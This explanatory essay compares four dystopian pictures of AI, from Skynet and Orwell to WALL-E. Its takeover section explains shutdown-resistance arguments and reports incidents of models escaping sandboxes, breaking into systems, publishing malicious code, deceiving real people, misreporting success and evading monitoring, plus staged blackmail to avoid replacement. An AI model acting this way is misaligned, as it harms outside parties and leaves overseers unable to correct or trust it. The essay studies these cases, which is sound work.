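# Dystopian pictures of AI compared: machine takeover, surveillance, mass automation and passive abundance

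## The four futures and the terms used to compare them

Dystopian pictures of artificial intelligence (AI) describe futures in which intelligent machines leave people much worse off than today. Four recur in novels, films and political argument: machines seize power, let the powerful watch everyone, leave most people without work, or give people everything they want and leave them idle. Public debate often treats the four as one, although a measure against one may do nothing about another.

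A takeover scenario is a future in which AI systems seize power from humans. The standard example is Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. Skynet becomes self-aware, judges people a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors.

In a surveillance scenario, a state or company uses machines to watch and control a population. The best-known version is George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Its ruling Party puts a telescreen, a television that also picks up sound and images, in every member's home, and members cannot tell when someone is watching. People run the machines, which have no will of their own.

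Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), describes a mass-automation scenario, a future in which machines do most paid work and most people lose income, bargaining power or standing. In the novel, a small class of engineers and managers runs the automatic factories that supply America with goods. Most other people have enough to live on, but hardly anyone needs them, and they can choose between the army and make-work on the roads.

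In a passive-abundance scenario, machines meet every want and people lose skill, purpose or self-government. In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), humans have lived on a spaceship for centuries. Robots feed, carry and entertain them, and the passengers can barely walk. The usual term for losing skill and self-reliance by handing tasks to machines is enfeeblement.

### Warnings and forecasts

According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Dystopias*, John Stuart Mill was an early user of the word "dystopia", in a parliamentary speech in 1868. Lyman Tower Sargent, a scholar of utopian writing, defines a dystopia as a detailed picture of a non-existent society that its author meant readers of the time to see as considerably worse than their own. His definition, quoted in the University of Brighton's *Theses on Dystopia*, is a common starting point today.

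Orwell's Oceania fits that definition better than Skynet's battlefield does. *Theses on Dystopia* distinguishes dystopias from post-apocalyptic stories because the survivors of a catastrophe may build something good or bad, and because there is no dystopia without humans. According to the SF Encyclopedia, dystopias throughout the genre have a ruling elite that oppresses the majority and regiments society as a whole. A takeover that killed everybody would therefore be a catastrophe but not, strictly, a dystopia. Everyday usage is looser and covers all four futures.

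A forecast is a claim that something will probably happen, while a warning is a claim that it will happen unless people change course. Events prove a forecast right or wrong, but a warning has succeeded if the event never comes. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas on this point: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists because things had turned out well.

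Most dystopian fiction began as a warning. Orwell said his novel was difficult to write, whereas "a book of anticipations" would have been comparatively simple. So the absence of telescreens in 1984 doesn't refute *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But a warning doesn't give the probability of what it describes, and Jonas's defence makes warnings hard to test, since whoever raised the alarm can claim the credit when nothing happens. Evidence for a scenario has to come from its separate steps, not from the story's fame: whether machines can do what the story requires, whether anyone has a reason to use them that way, and whether other people would fail to stop it.

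Readers and writers do not always distinguish a dystopia meant as a warning from one meant as a prediction. According to the SF Encyclopedia, British and American society lost faith in a better future in the decades after the Second World War, and the dystopian image changed from a literary warning into something people expected.

### From stories to decisions

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops on how people portray AI. More than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and business people took part. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), the Royal Society's report from the workshops, argues that because most people know little about how the technology works, they form their expectations from the applications they have used and the stories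 they have come across.

The report describes several ways these stories can cause harm. Inflated hopes draw research money away from other fields and reduce public trust in the technology when it disappoints. False fears lead people to refuse useful systems and draw attention away from less dramatic present problems, such as biased decisions by machine-learning systems and the erosion of privacy. Policymakers respond to the prevalent stories because they or the public believe them, and may then regulate too much, too little or the wrong thing.

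Some workshop participants also saw a use for fear, because they thought that dread of nuclear power had helped to build attention to safety into that industry. Sarah Dillon, one of the project's leaders, went further in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, describing science fiction as a body of thought experiments that researchers should treat as an important dataset. The Royal Society report observes that conflict holds an audience and a perfect world makes a dull story, so this dataset is skewed towards disasters, whether or not they are likely.

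The report's argument is stronger than its evidence. It summarises workshop discussions, mostly about Britain and the rest of the English-speaking West, and lists a large survey of science fiction's influence on AI researchers as work still to be done. It also suggested that human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. That estimate, made four years before ChatGPT, looks much less plausible now. This weakens the claim that alarming stories simply don't match the technology, but the worry about misdirected attention doesn't depend on the estimate.

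Social scientists have two terms for how a story might influence a decision. One is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and others recede. The report's example is climate change. People who frame it as a matter of technology look to inventions such as geoengineering, while people who frame it as an environmental concern look to politics, economics and behaviour, though both groups may agree on every measurement. Similarly, one speaker can present a network of face-recognition cameras as a tool against crime and another can present it as the first telescreens, even if they agree on what the cameras do.

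A sociotechnical imaginary is a larger and more durable vision of the future, shared and backed by institutions, that guides decisions about technology. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) quotes Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Despite the word "desirable", Jasanoff and Kim allow for negative imaginings as well, and a feared future can serve as the reason for pursuing a preferred one. The film *The Terminator* is not an imaginary by itself, but it would become part of one if governments or companies built their plans, budgets or laws around the future it depicts. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses the concept to examine how stories about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do.

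### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on the Royal Society project, drew up a map of the stories themselves. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. The collection included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older classics, and non-fiction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, describes it. Cave and Dihal found four hopes, each with a fear attached:

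- Immortality is the hope that AI will let people live much longer, for instance through personalised medicine and new drugs. Its counterpart is inhumanity: in pursuit of a longer life a person may lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- Ease is freedom from work. The fear that goes with it is obsolescence, in which the machines that relieve people of their tasks also make them redundant.
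- Gratification is the use of AI to fulfil desires, from entertainment to companionship. It can tip into alienation, where people prefer machines to one another and so become redundant to each other.
- Dominance is power over others, through new means of defence and security. The matching fear is an uprising, in which that power turns on the people who built it.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal describe a rough order to the hopes. People want first to stay alive, then to escape drudgery, then to enjoy the time they have gained, and finally to protect this happy life.

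Whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes about depends on whether people keep control of the machine. An analysis of film subtitles for the first Royal Society workshop also found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI. *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) explains that the fear keeps coming back because a machine that could fulfil the hopes would need intellect and agency, which would also make it able to refuse. People want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and these two demands conflict.

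The scheme describes English-language Western stories and may not fit stories from other languages and cultures. British media most often use the Terminator to represent an intelligent machine. The Japanese equivalent, according to the Royal Society report, is Doraemon, a podgy and friendly robot cat.

The takeover scenario is almost by definition the uprising, and Skynet, a defence network that attacks the people it should defend, shows how dominance can lead to it. Mass automation belongs under obsolescence but is narrower, since it concerns income, bargaining power and standing. Passive abundance fits two pairs. Machines fully deliver ease and gratification, and as a result people grow dependent, which resembles obsolescence, and drift apart, which is alienation. These two fears also overlapped when Cave and colleagues turned their pairs into statements for a survey of the British public.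 Their wording for obsolescence included over-reliance on machines and the replacement of relationships as well as jobs, and they attributed the overlap with alienation to an oversight. Immortality and inhumanity correspond to none of the four scenarios.

Surveillance has no clear place in Cave and Dihal's scheme. The nearest heading is dominance, but they class dominance as a hope, from the standpoint of whoever holds the power, and the fear they attach to it is that the machines rebel. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the harm comes instead from the Party's complete control over the telescreens. The victims are the "others" over whom the Party has gained power.

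The gap becomes clear when people apply the scheme. Baker sorts several films by the four pairs and finds all four fears in *Minority Report* (2002), a film about constant biometric surveillance and arrests for crimes that nobody has yet committed. None of the eight statements in the British survey mentions surveillance, and the one on dominance is about smarter weapons. The choice of works may explain part of this, because a search for stories about intelligent machines could easily miss Orwell, whose telescreens need human watchers. A defender of the scheme could still classify surveillance as dominance from the viewpoint of the people being controlled, but only after asking whose control is at stake.

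### Five questions

Five questions put the scenarios on the same footing: who holds power at the end, what people lose, whether anyone intends harm, how fast the change happens, and whether the victims consent. "The end" here is the last step of the causal chain, not the last scene, since films like to finish with a rescue. The four example stories give these answers:

| | *The Terminator* | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | *Player Piano* | *WALL-E* |
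|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | The machines | The Party | Engineers and managers | The ship's autopilot, behind a nominal captain |
| What do people lose? | Their lives, in most cases | Privacy and independent thought | Useful work and standing | Skill, fitness and self-government |
| Does anyone intend harm? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How fast? | Within a day | Within a few decades | During a war and the decade after it | Over centuries |
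| Do the victims consent? | No | No, though the Party extracts agreement by force | In part, as consumers of cheap goods | Largely, through comfort |

Some of the answers change outside fiction, most of all the one on intent. A "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that nearly all serious accounts of it reject the idea of hostile robots. In these accounts, the danger is indifference, where a powerful system pursues some goal without taking account of the people in its way. A takeover scenario therefore doesn't require malice like Skynet's.

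How serious a loss is depends partly on whether people can reverse it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A machine takeover could clearly be one, but a period of mass unemployment, however cruel, would not be unless it led to something permanent. The speed of a change also affects how easily people can recover. A slow change leaves time to correct it, but it may never produce a single alarming event that prompts people to act.

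Consent is the hardest of the five to judge. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* quotes Bostrom on a "false utopia", a situation that people might judge desirable even though they have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. The passengers in *WALL-E* have no complaints, and a frightened population may welcome cameras. In both cases, it matters whether people knew what they were giving up when they agreed, and whether they can still change their minds.

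## Machine takeover: from R.U.R. to Skynet

The takeover plot is older than the electronic computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in January 1921, a factory makes artificial workers from synthetic living matter and sells them worldwide. Čapek named them robots, after *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. Governments buy robots as soldiers, most people stop working, and women stop having children. The robots rebel only after a scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people, with something like human feelings. Those robots lead a slave revolt that kills everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

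In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine that takes over is a defence computer. The United States gives Colossus sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. Colossus ends up ruling the world, and justifies this by saying that it was built to prevent war and has now made war impossible.

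HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five crew after learning that two of them may disconnect it. HAL considers the mission too important to leave to them. Skynet first appeared in *The Terminator* (1984). In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, machines have already defeated humanity. They keep people in pods as a source of power and feed them a simulation of ordinary life. Nobody remembers which side attacked first, but humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power.

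The machines' motives vary. Čapek's robots resent their servitude, Colossus and HAL carry out purposes that people gave them, and Skynet defends itself. In *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith is openly disgusted by humans. In all of these stories except *The Matrix*, which begins long after the war, people hand over their labour, weapons or life support to machines before anything goes wrong.

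### Skynet's chain, step by step

Researchers use "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one of the best-known arguments for the danger in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that when designers give a machine a fixed objective, they leave out something people care about, because nobody can write down everything that matters. A capable machine pursues the objective anyway. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would make almost any objective harder to achieve. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. This pattern is called instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

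*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, analyzes when a machine would accept an off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action worth *u* to its owner, but doesn't know whether *u* is positive or negative. Acting at once has an expected value of E[*u*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine instead proposes the action and the owner judges correctly, the owner vetoes it whenever *u* is negative. The expected value is then E[max(*u*, 0)], which is at least as high as either alternative. The advantage comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty about *u*. A machine that is certain its objective is right gains nothing from the veto, and if it thinks the owner might make a mistake, it does better by disabling the switch.

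The films explain Skynet in a few lines of dialogue, which a pseudonymous writer, skluug, collected in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The explanation begins with delegated military command. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a funding bill passes, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make decisions about strategic defence. In Russell's argument, the machine must have enough access to the world to do serious damage, or enough skill to gain that access. A system that runs company networks or laboratories might have both without commanding an army, and nuclear weapons would only make the damage quicker to achieve. Still, speakers in arms talks and in Congress borrow delegated military command more readily than any other step in the story.

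In the film, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. The technical argument requires self-awareness only in the sense that the machine has accurate information about its own situation, including the fact that operators can switch it off. A program can use that information whether or not it is conscious. Skynet also learns "at a geometric rate". Learning that fast would make the danger worse by leaving operators little time to notice a mistake, but slower versions of the argument do not depend on it.

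Next, the operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. In Russell's argument, the mere possibility of being shut down is enough to give a machine a reason to resist. A machine that expected interference might act long before anyone tried to shut it down, by copying itself elsewhere or by behaving well until a shutdown would no longer work. The film is therefore right about the incentive but probably wrong about the timing, because its operators notice that something is wrong before Skynet fights back.

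Skynet then judges that humans are the threat, and in the first film this means all people, "not just the ones on the other side". The argument requires only the weaker claim that people stand between the machine and its objective. It doesn't involve hatred, and as skluug points out, neither do these lines. Skynet's hostility comes from self-preservation. Viewers who remember a machine that hates humanity may be thinking of Agent Smith.

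The last step, war, is the least necessary to the argument. The film's plot requires a long war that humans might win, but a much more capable system could win without a battle, and people could also lose control gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a future in which people come to rely on systems that seek influence, then discover during a breakdown that nobody can take that influence back. By influence he means control over resources in general, including armed forces.

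The films never make clear what objective Skynet had beyond defence, but Russell's whole argument depends on the machine's objective. Someone who learned about the risk only from *The Terminator* would watch for consciousness and armed robots, and might ignore a badly specified goal in a system that nobody thinks of as a weapon. *Colossus* is the better guide because its machine does what its makers asked.

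### Is the comparison fair?

Many people who work on AI risk dislike the Terminator as an image of it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, found that press reports on its early AI work always featured the killer robot. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, argues in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when real systems have no malevolence and no human intent. Her objection works well against Agent Smith but is weaker against Skynet, whose motive in the first two films requires no malevolence.

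Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more general objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He notes that storytellers choose events for their entertainment value, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Correcting for that bias would not be enough, he argues, because a storyteller can't write "I don't know" or give a probability for each possibility, and has to pick one spaceship, one weapon and one outcome.

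People then adopt a story's details all together. Yudkowsky compares asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, to making a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits would single out one in roughly 10^30. Nearly all of the work lies in finding a reason to consider that possibility, and people who take it from the film skip that work. He also noticed that people cited *The Terminator* as if it were history, asking whether a smart AI hadn't already led to nuclear war as though this had happened on another planet.

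This argument applies equally to sceptics. If films have no bearing on how likely a takeover is, saying "that sounds like *The Terminator*" doesn't answer Russell.

skluug defends the comparison on the ground that the danger rests on two premises which the film shares: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Denying the likeness and then describing machines that wipe out humanity will only confuse an audience, and it is also, in skluug's view, dishonest. The essay concedes that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet is never particularly clever. But a cleverer machine would make the real risk "worse than Terminator", not unlike it.

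Most of Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to skluug's essay, which uses the film mainly to describe a risk. It applies only near the end, where skluug claims that people write these stories because AI might turn on humanity. *R.U.R.* is evidence against that claim, because Čapek based its plot on human servitude before anyone had a computer. The essay's practical case is also weak. It relies on the philosopher Toby Ord's account, in which two asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, coincided with political support for asteroid defence. Ord also says that astronomers had recently watched a comet strike Jupiter, which may have mattered more than either film.

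So skluug is right about motive, and the usual complaint is wrong. But the comparison fails where it suggests that the danger will start with a machine becoming self-aware, or that robots with guns will be the first sign.

A deeper disagreement is over whether machines would resist people at all. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that the drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, and that machines will lack them unless engineers put them in. Russell answers that no such drive is necessary, because a robot sent to fetch coffee would protect itself in order to complete the task. Much of this dispute depends on the factual question of whether trained systems pursue their tasks so persistently that they treat rules, safeguards and people as obstacles.

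### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, during a cybersecurity test. It then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

The incident prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. In September it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

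In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 found an email provider that would let it register an account with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and published malicious code there. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements as sincere. Its researchers later re-ran the episode from various points with edited evidence. Making the surroundings look more real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the proof that they were real was unambiguous.

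Anthropic calls the faults recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. One of the company's new monitoring systems would have missed the attack because the model said it believed it was in a simulation.

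The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a different kind of incident in August. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that, during the institute's tests, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The models also pressured a human whose approval they needed. The institute had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had prompted the deception. The institute had not previously seen deception this severe aimed at a real person.

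Fortune (2026) reported that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC it is risky to describe these systems as going rogue. In the Anthropic case, he said, the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. That was a reasonable reading in early August, when Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment makes it harder to defend, because people had told Mythos 5 to attack a fictional target and it kept attacking real ones despite strong evidence that they were real. Seth is still right that the model was not pursuing a goal of its own.

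Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less dramatic behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool.

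In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. Anthropic calls most of the October behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

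Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effects in the world. They are still informative for the takeover argument because many of the October cases, unlike the break-ins, apparently did not begin with an instruction to attack something. Persistence, in which a system breaks a rule that stands in the way of its task, is a mild form of what Russell describes.

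AI agents also misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These rates are low, but agents now handle so many tasks that 2% would be a large number of cases.

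The 2026 record supports some steps in Skynet's chain and not others. People and companies already routinely delegate to these systems, giving them internet access, credentials and the power to change code. The models pursued assigned tasks past limits they should have respected, and in the UK incident a model treated a person as an obstacle to get around. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In some runs the models tried to stop the exercise. One experimental model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it kept going in most re-runs.

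Shutdown is the step with the weakest support from real events, because the evidence for it comes from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. In Anthropic's later case studies, some models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. These results show that models can behave this way in situations researchers arranged to provoke it.

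Safety tests can make models look either more or less dangerous than they are in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results a great deal. Some alarming test results may therefore exaggerate how models behave in use. But Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's.

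Anthropic's own estimates of the overall danger have been low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company wrote that it did not believe its newest model had dangerous, coherent goals, though it had seen a willingness to misbehave to finish tasks. The incidents that came to light from July onwards fit that description, but they were more serious than anything the company had reported before. Anthropic is judging its own products, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four break-ins with wide access to records and staff.

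### Do stories about hostile AI make models worse?

Language models learn by predicting text, including a century of stories about robot revolts. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that models learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

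An early experiment at Anthropic supported the idea. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude either as often cheating on its tasks or as never cheating. The documents contained no worked examples of cheating, but models trained on the descriptions of a cheating Claude became more inclined to cheat. Further standard training removed the most serious cheating.

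*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It compared four versions of a small, 6.9-billion-parameter language model that differed only in what the training text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from the second version's text, including passages about villains such as HAL. They added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the text for the remaining two. In these documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations behave badly for one version and well for the other.

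Each model then answered 4,174 questions. A question described a situation and offered two actions, one acceptable and one that would suit a deceptive or power-seeking AI. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, and kept the other 1,503 back to see whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
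|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing talk of AI helped, and adding good examples helped far more. Adding bad examples did little harm by comparison, and that harm did not carry over to the other questions. With only two options, 51% is about what random guessing would produce. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the version with added bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Bad examples caused lasting harm only when the researchers added them late in training.

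The experiment also doesn't show that fiction is to blame. The filter removed journalism and safety research along with science fiction, and the synthetic documents mixed film summaries with news stories and academic papers. A safety researcher's warning might do as much harm as *The Terminator*. Tice and colleagues did not test hostile fiction on its own. They did test thousands of stories about friendly AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, while the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions. They trained each version only once, and a small model's multiple-choice answers are very different from the actions of an agent with access to a company's email.

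Anthropic has made the stronger claim about a full-sized model. Its researchers concluded that Claude's blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. They then trained Claude on the company's written principles and stories about cooperative AI. NDTV reports that blackmail fell to around 3%, and that models released since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in testing. Because the training combined the principles with the stories, the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. It also doesn't prove that the internet text caused the blackmail, since good examples could suppress a habit that came from somewhere else. Mythos 5 shows that a model with a clean record on blackmail can still be reckless in another setting.

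A rival explanation gives stories a smaller part. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in training by cheating. Researchers trained a model on real programming exercises where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, and it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. Part of that misbehaviour seems to have come from what the model had learned to associate with cheating, and it could have picked up those associations from almost any human writing about dishonesty, not just stories about robots.

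## Surveillance: from the telescreen to automated watching

A surveillance scenario, unlike a takeover, works best with machines that do exactly what their owners ask, and the earliest famous version relies very little on machines. In *We*, which Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote in Soviet Russia in 1920, the people of a future city have numbers instead of names and live in glass apartments. They may lower their curtains only with a permit, on days set aside for sex. A secret police force, the Guardians, reads their letters, and membranes along the avenues record what people say. The narrator, an engineer called D-503, approves of this because he believes honest people have nothing to hide from one another.

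Everyone in Zamyatin's city can see everyone else, but in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) only the Thought Police watch through the telescreens. Winston Smith, a minor Party member, can turn down the volume on his telescreen but can't switch it off, and he puts on a look of quiet optimism before he turns to face it.

In Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report* (1956), three mutants called precogs foresee crimes, a computer compares their reports, and a police division called Precrime locks people up before they can commit them. Steven Spielberg's 2002 film limits the system to murder and adds scanners that recognise people by their eyes. According to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, it is hard to imagine discussing AI predictions of human behaviour without mentioning *Minority Report*.

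In "Nosedive" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, people monitor each other without any secret police. They use their phones to rate each other from one to five stars after every encounter, and their average determines where they can live and whether they can board a plane.

### Fear, prediction and scoring

These stories contain three different mechanisms, which often operate together but don't depend on each other.

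The telescreen works partly through self-censorship. Winston expects terrible punishment if he slips, so he behaves as if somebody were always watching, and after enough years he does so by instinct. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had proposed the same principle in the 1790s for a prison he called the panopticon, where one hidden inspector could keep every inmate in order. This method needs few guards because the prisoners mostly police themselves, but it works only if they believe in the threat.

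Police who act on predictions punish people for crimes they have not yet committed. "We're taking in individuals who have broken no law," says John Anderton, the head of Precrime, in Dick's story. He admits that in a sense his prisoners are innocent. Orwell's Party also punishes people this way, but without precogs, purging those who might one day commit a crime. Such predictions are impossible to check, because once the police have locked a man up, nobody can find out whether he would have killed anyone.

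Dick adds a second problem, which is that a forecast can change what it predicts. Anderton reads a forecast that he will commit a murder, and knowing this changes what he intends to do. The three precogs had made their reports one after another, each taking account of how he would react to the one before, so all three were different. Real forecasts can change the crime records that seem to support them. If a program sends police to a neighbourhood, they will record more offences there, which then appears to confirm the program's choice.

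Scoring makes access to ordinary goods and services depend on conduct. Lacie, the heroine of "Nosedive", starts with a rating of 4.2 and wants 4.5 to get a discount on a luxury flat. A few bad encounters lower her rating to 4.183, so when her flight is cancelled she can't book a seat on another, which requires 4.2. She loses her temper, and airport security takes a full point off her score for a day. A lorry driver she meets lost her husband after a hospital gave his cancer treatment to someone with a higher score. People also enforce the system on each other. Lacie's old friend withdraws her wedding invitation because a low-rated guest would damage the friend's own rating.

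Scoring works even on people who know exactly when others are watching them. A public notice of when the cameras were running would have helped Winston a good deal, but not Lacie, who needed a way to contest her rating or a rule barring airlines from using it.

### How many people does it take to watch everyone?

The state in Orwell's novel constantly watches only those citizens "important enough to be worth watching". The "proles", the working masses, make up 85% of the population, and most have no telescreen at home. A few agents move among them, spreading rumours and picking out anyone who might become dangerous.

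If *N* people each talk for *h* hours a day, and each listener works a shift of *s* hours, then hearing everything takes *N* × *h* ÷ *s* listeners. For a million people who each talk for one hour a day, with eight-hour shifts, that is 1,000,000 × 1 ÷ 8 = 125,000 listeners working seven days a week, or 175,000 working five.

Orwell gives enough figures to apply this to Oceania. The Inner Party has six million members, a little under 2% of the population, so Oceania has slightly more than 300 million people. The whole Party is about 15% of that, or 45 million. Listening to each member for an hour a day would take 5.6 million people, almost the entire Inner Party. Watching each of them round the clock would take 135 million, three times as many people as the Party has. Winston thinks it conceivable that the Thought Police watch everybody all the time, but each officer would have to follow dozens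 of screens at once. The Party therefore has to rely on Winston not knowing whether he is being watched at any given moment.

East Germany shows how far a real state went with human watchers. At its height the Stasi, the country's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, and towards the end it also had some 189,000 unofficial informants, in a population of roughly 16.4 million. Even if all of them had done nothing but listen, the Stasi would have needed more than seven times as many to hear one hour a day from everyone. It concentrated on chosen targets instead. It secretly wrecked the careers and friendships of some dissidents, often before they had done anything, using a method called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition".

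Machines largely remove this limit. In 2025 OpenAI charged $0.003 a minute, or 18 cents an hour, for its cheaper speech-transcription model. At that price, transcribing an hour of speech a day from each of a million people would cost $180,000 a day, or about $66 million a year.

Having a language model read the transcripts would add to the cost. An hour of uninterrupted speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family cost $0.10 per million input tokens when it came out in April 2025. At that price, reading all million transcripts once would cost $1,200 a day. These are retail prices for a customer without its own hardware. They exclude the microphones, the storage and, above all, the people who act on the results.

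Investigators are still a constraint, because the program that reads the messages makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 people in a million are plotting something, and that the program catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,999 innocent people along with the 90 plotters, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. At one working day per case, investigators would need about 10,000 days to check them all. A government that wants to punish only the guilty would soon run short of staff again, but one that doesn't mind punishing the innocent, like Orwell's Party, would not.

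### What governments have built

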